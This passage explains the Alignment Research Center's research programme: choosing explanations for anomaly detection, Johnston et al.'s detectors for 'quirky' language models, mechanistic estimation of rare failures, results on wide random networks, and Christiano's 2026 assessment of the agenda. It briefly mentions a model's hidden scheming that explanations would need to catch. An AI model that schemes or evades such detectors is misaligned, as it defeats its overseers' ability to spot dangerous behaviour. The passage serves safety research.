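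Irrelevant details can also make any case look anomalous. Suppose some distant cell is alive in the new case but was almost always dead in training. The argument "a glider passes while that cell is dead" explains nearly all the training cases but not the new one, even though the cell has nothing to do with the glider. ARC first hoped to choose the shortest explanation that covered most of the training cases. It thought this worked better than its other ways of regularizing a reporter, but not always. It then hoped to avoid the problem by finding one explanation and allowing only parts of it to be dropped, instead of searching through every possible argument.

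### Detectors and estimates

Johnston et al. (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detection without waiting for a theory of explanations. They used models that answer correctly for Alice and make errors for Bob, and trained detectors to flag cases that differed substantially from the training cases, using many kinds of features and scoring rules. Some detectors separated the Alice cases from the Bob cases very well on certain tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston et al. thought such methods might be good enough where little is at stake. These results provide little evidence about ARC's proposal, since a statistical detector can flag a case whose explanation is ordinary.

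ARC has concentrated on explanations themselves. The visitor who wrote *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) had found it hard to turn ELK into concrete experiments on current models, and by then ARC had adopted a more measurable goal. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets out to estimate a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs. Running a network *M* on 1/ε² random inputs gives an expected squared error of

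ε² × Var(*M*).

ARC's matching sampling principle is the conjecture that every network has an explanation, no larger than roughly the network itself, that allows a "mechanistic" estimate as accurate as one from sampling in about the same time. Here ε sets the accuracy and is unrelated to the limit on bad mechanisms. A mechanistic estimate follows from the network's structure and not from a sample of its behaviour, though ARC has no formal definition of this. Since an explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC requires it to work for many randomly chosen questions about the network.

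Structure helps most with rare events. Suppose a disaster happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the risk. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each probability separately and multiply them, which takes about three million runs. An algorithm would use such explanations, which may be as large and as opaque as the network. ARC does not expect people to understand them.

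In a talk, *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC described early experiments on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the network's internals beat plain random sampling, but more sophisticated methods that ignored the internals did even better. The team then turned to theory and simpler networks.

This approach had a clear success in 2026 with wide networks whose weights are still random. The algorithm in ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* passes an approximate probability distribution through the layers without running the network on any input. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. However, the method depends on the weights being random, because training can make complicated relationships between neurons important. ARC's predictor would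 be a trained network, so the next step is to extend the method to trained networks, which ARC expects to be much harder.

A former ARC researcher has also criticised the attempt to find explanations for trained networks. One objection in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that an explanation would have to cover a model's hidden scheming, which contributes nothing to its performance in training, without wasting space on everything else that contributes nothing. In a 2026 reply, someone who had since returned to ARC wrote that the organisation now has much clearer answers to most of the critic's questions, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

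In August 2026, Christiano returned to ARC as executive director. His announcement, *Returning to ARC*, describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second, to which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that something like gradient descent could do both. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and thinks that if the approach fails, there is a significant chance of learning this within six to twelve months. He still believes that explanations would allow a training loss to refer to the causes of sensor readings, which is what ELK needs. But ARC has done little recent work on that part, because he expects the main difficulty to be finding explanations at all.
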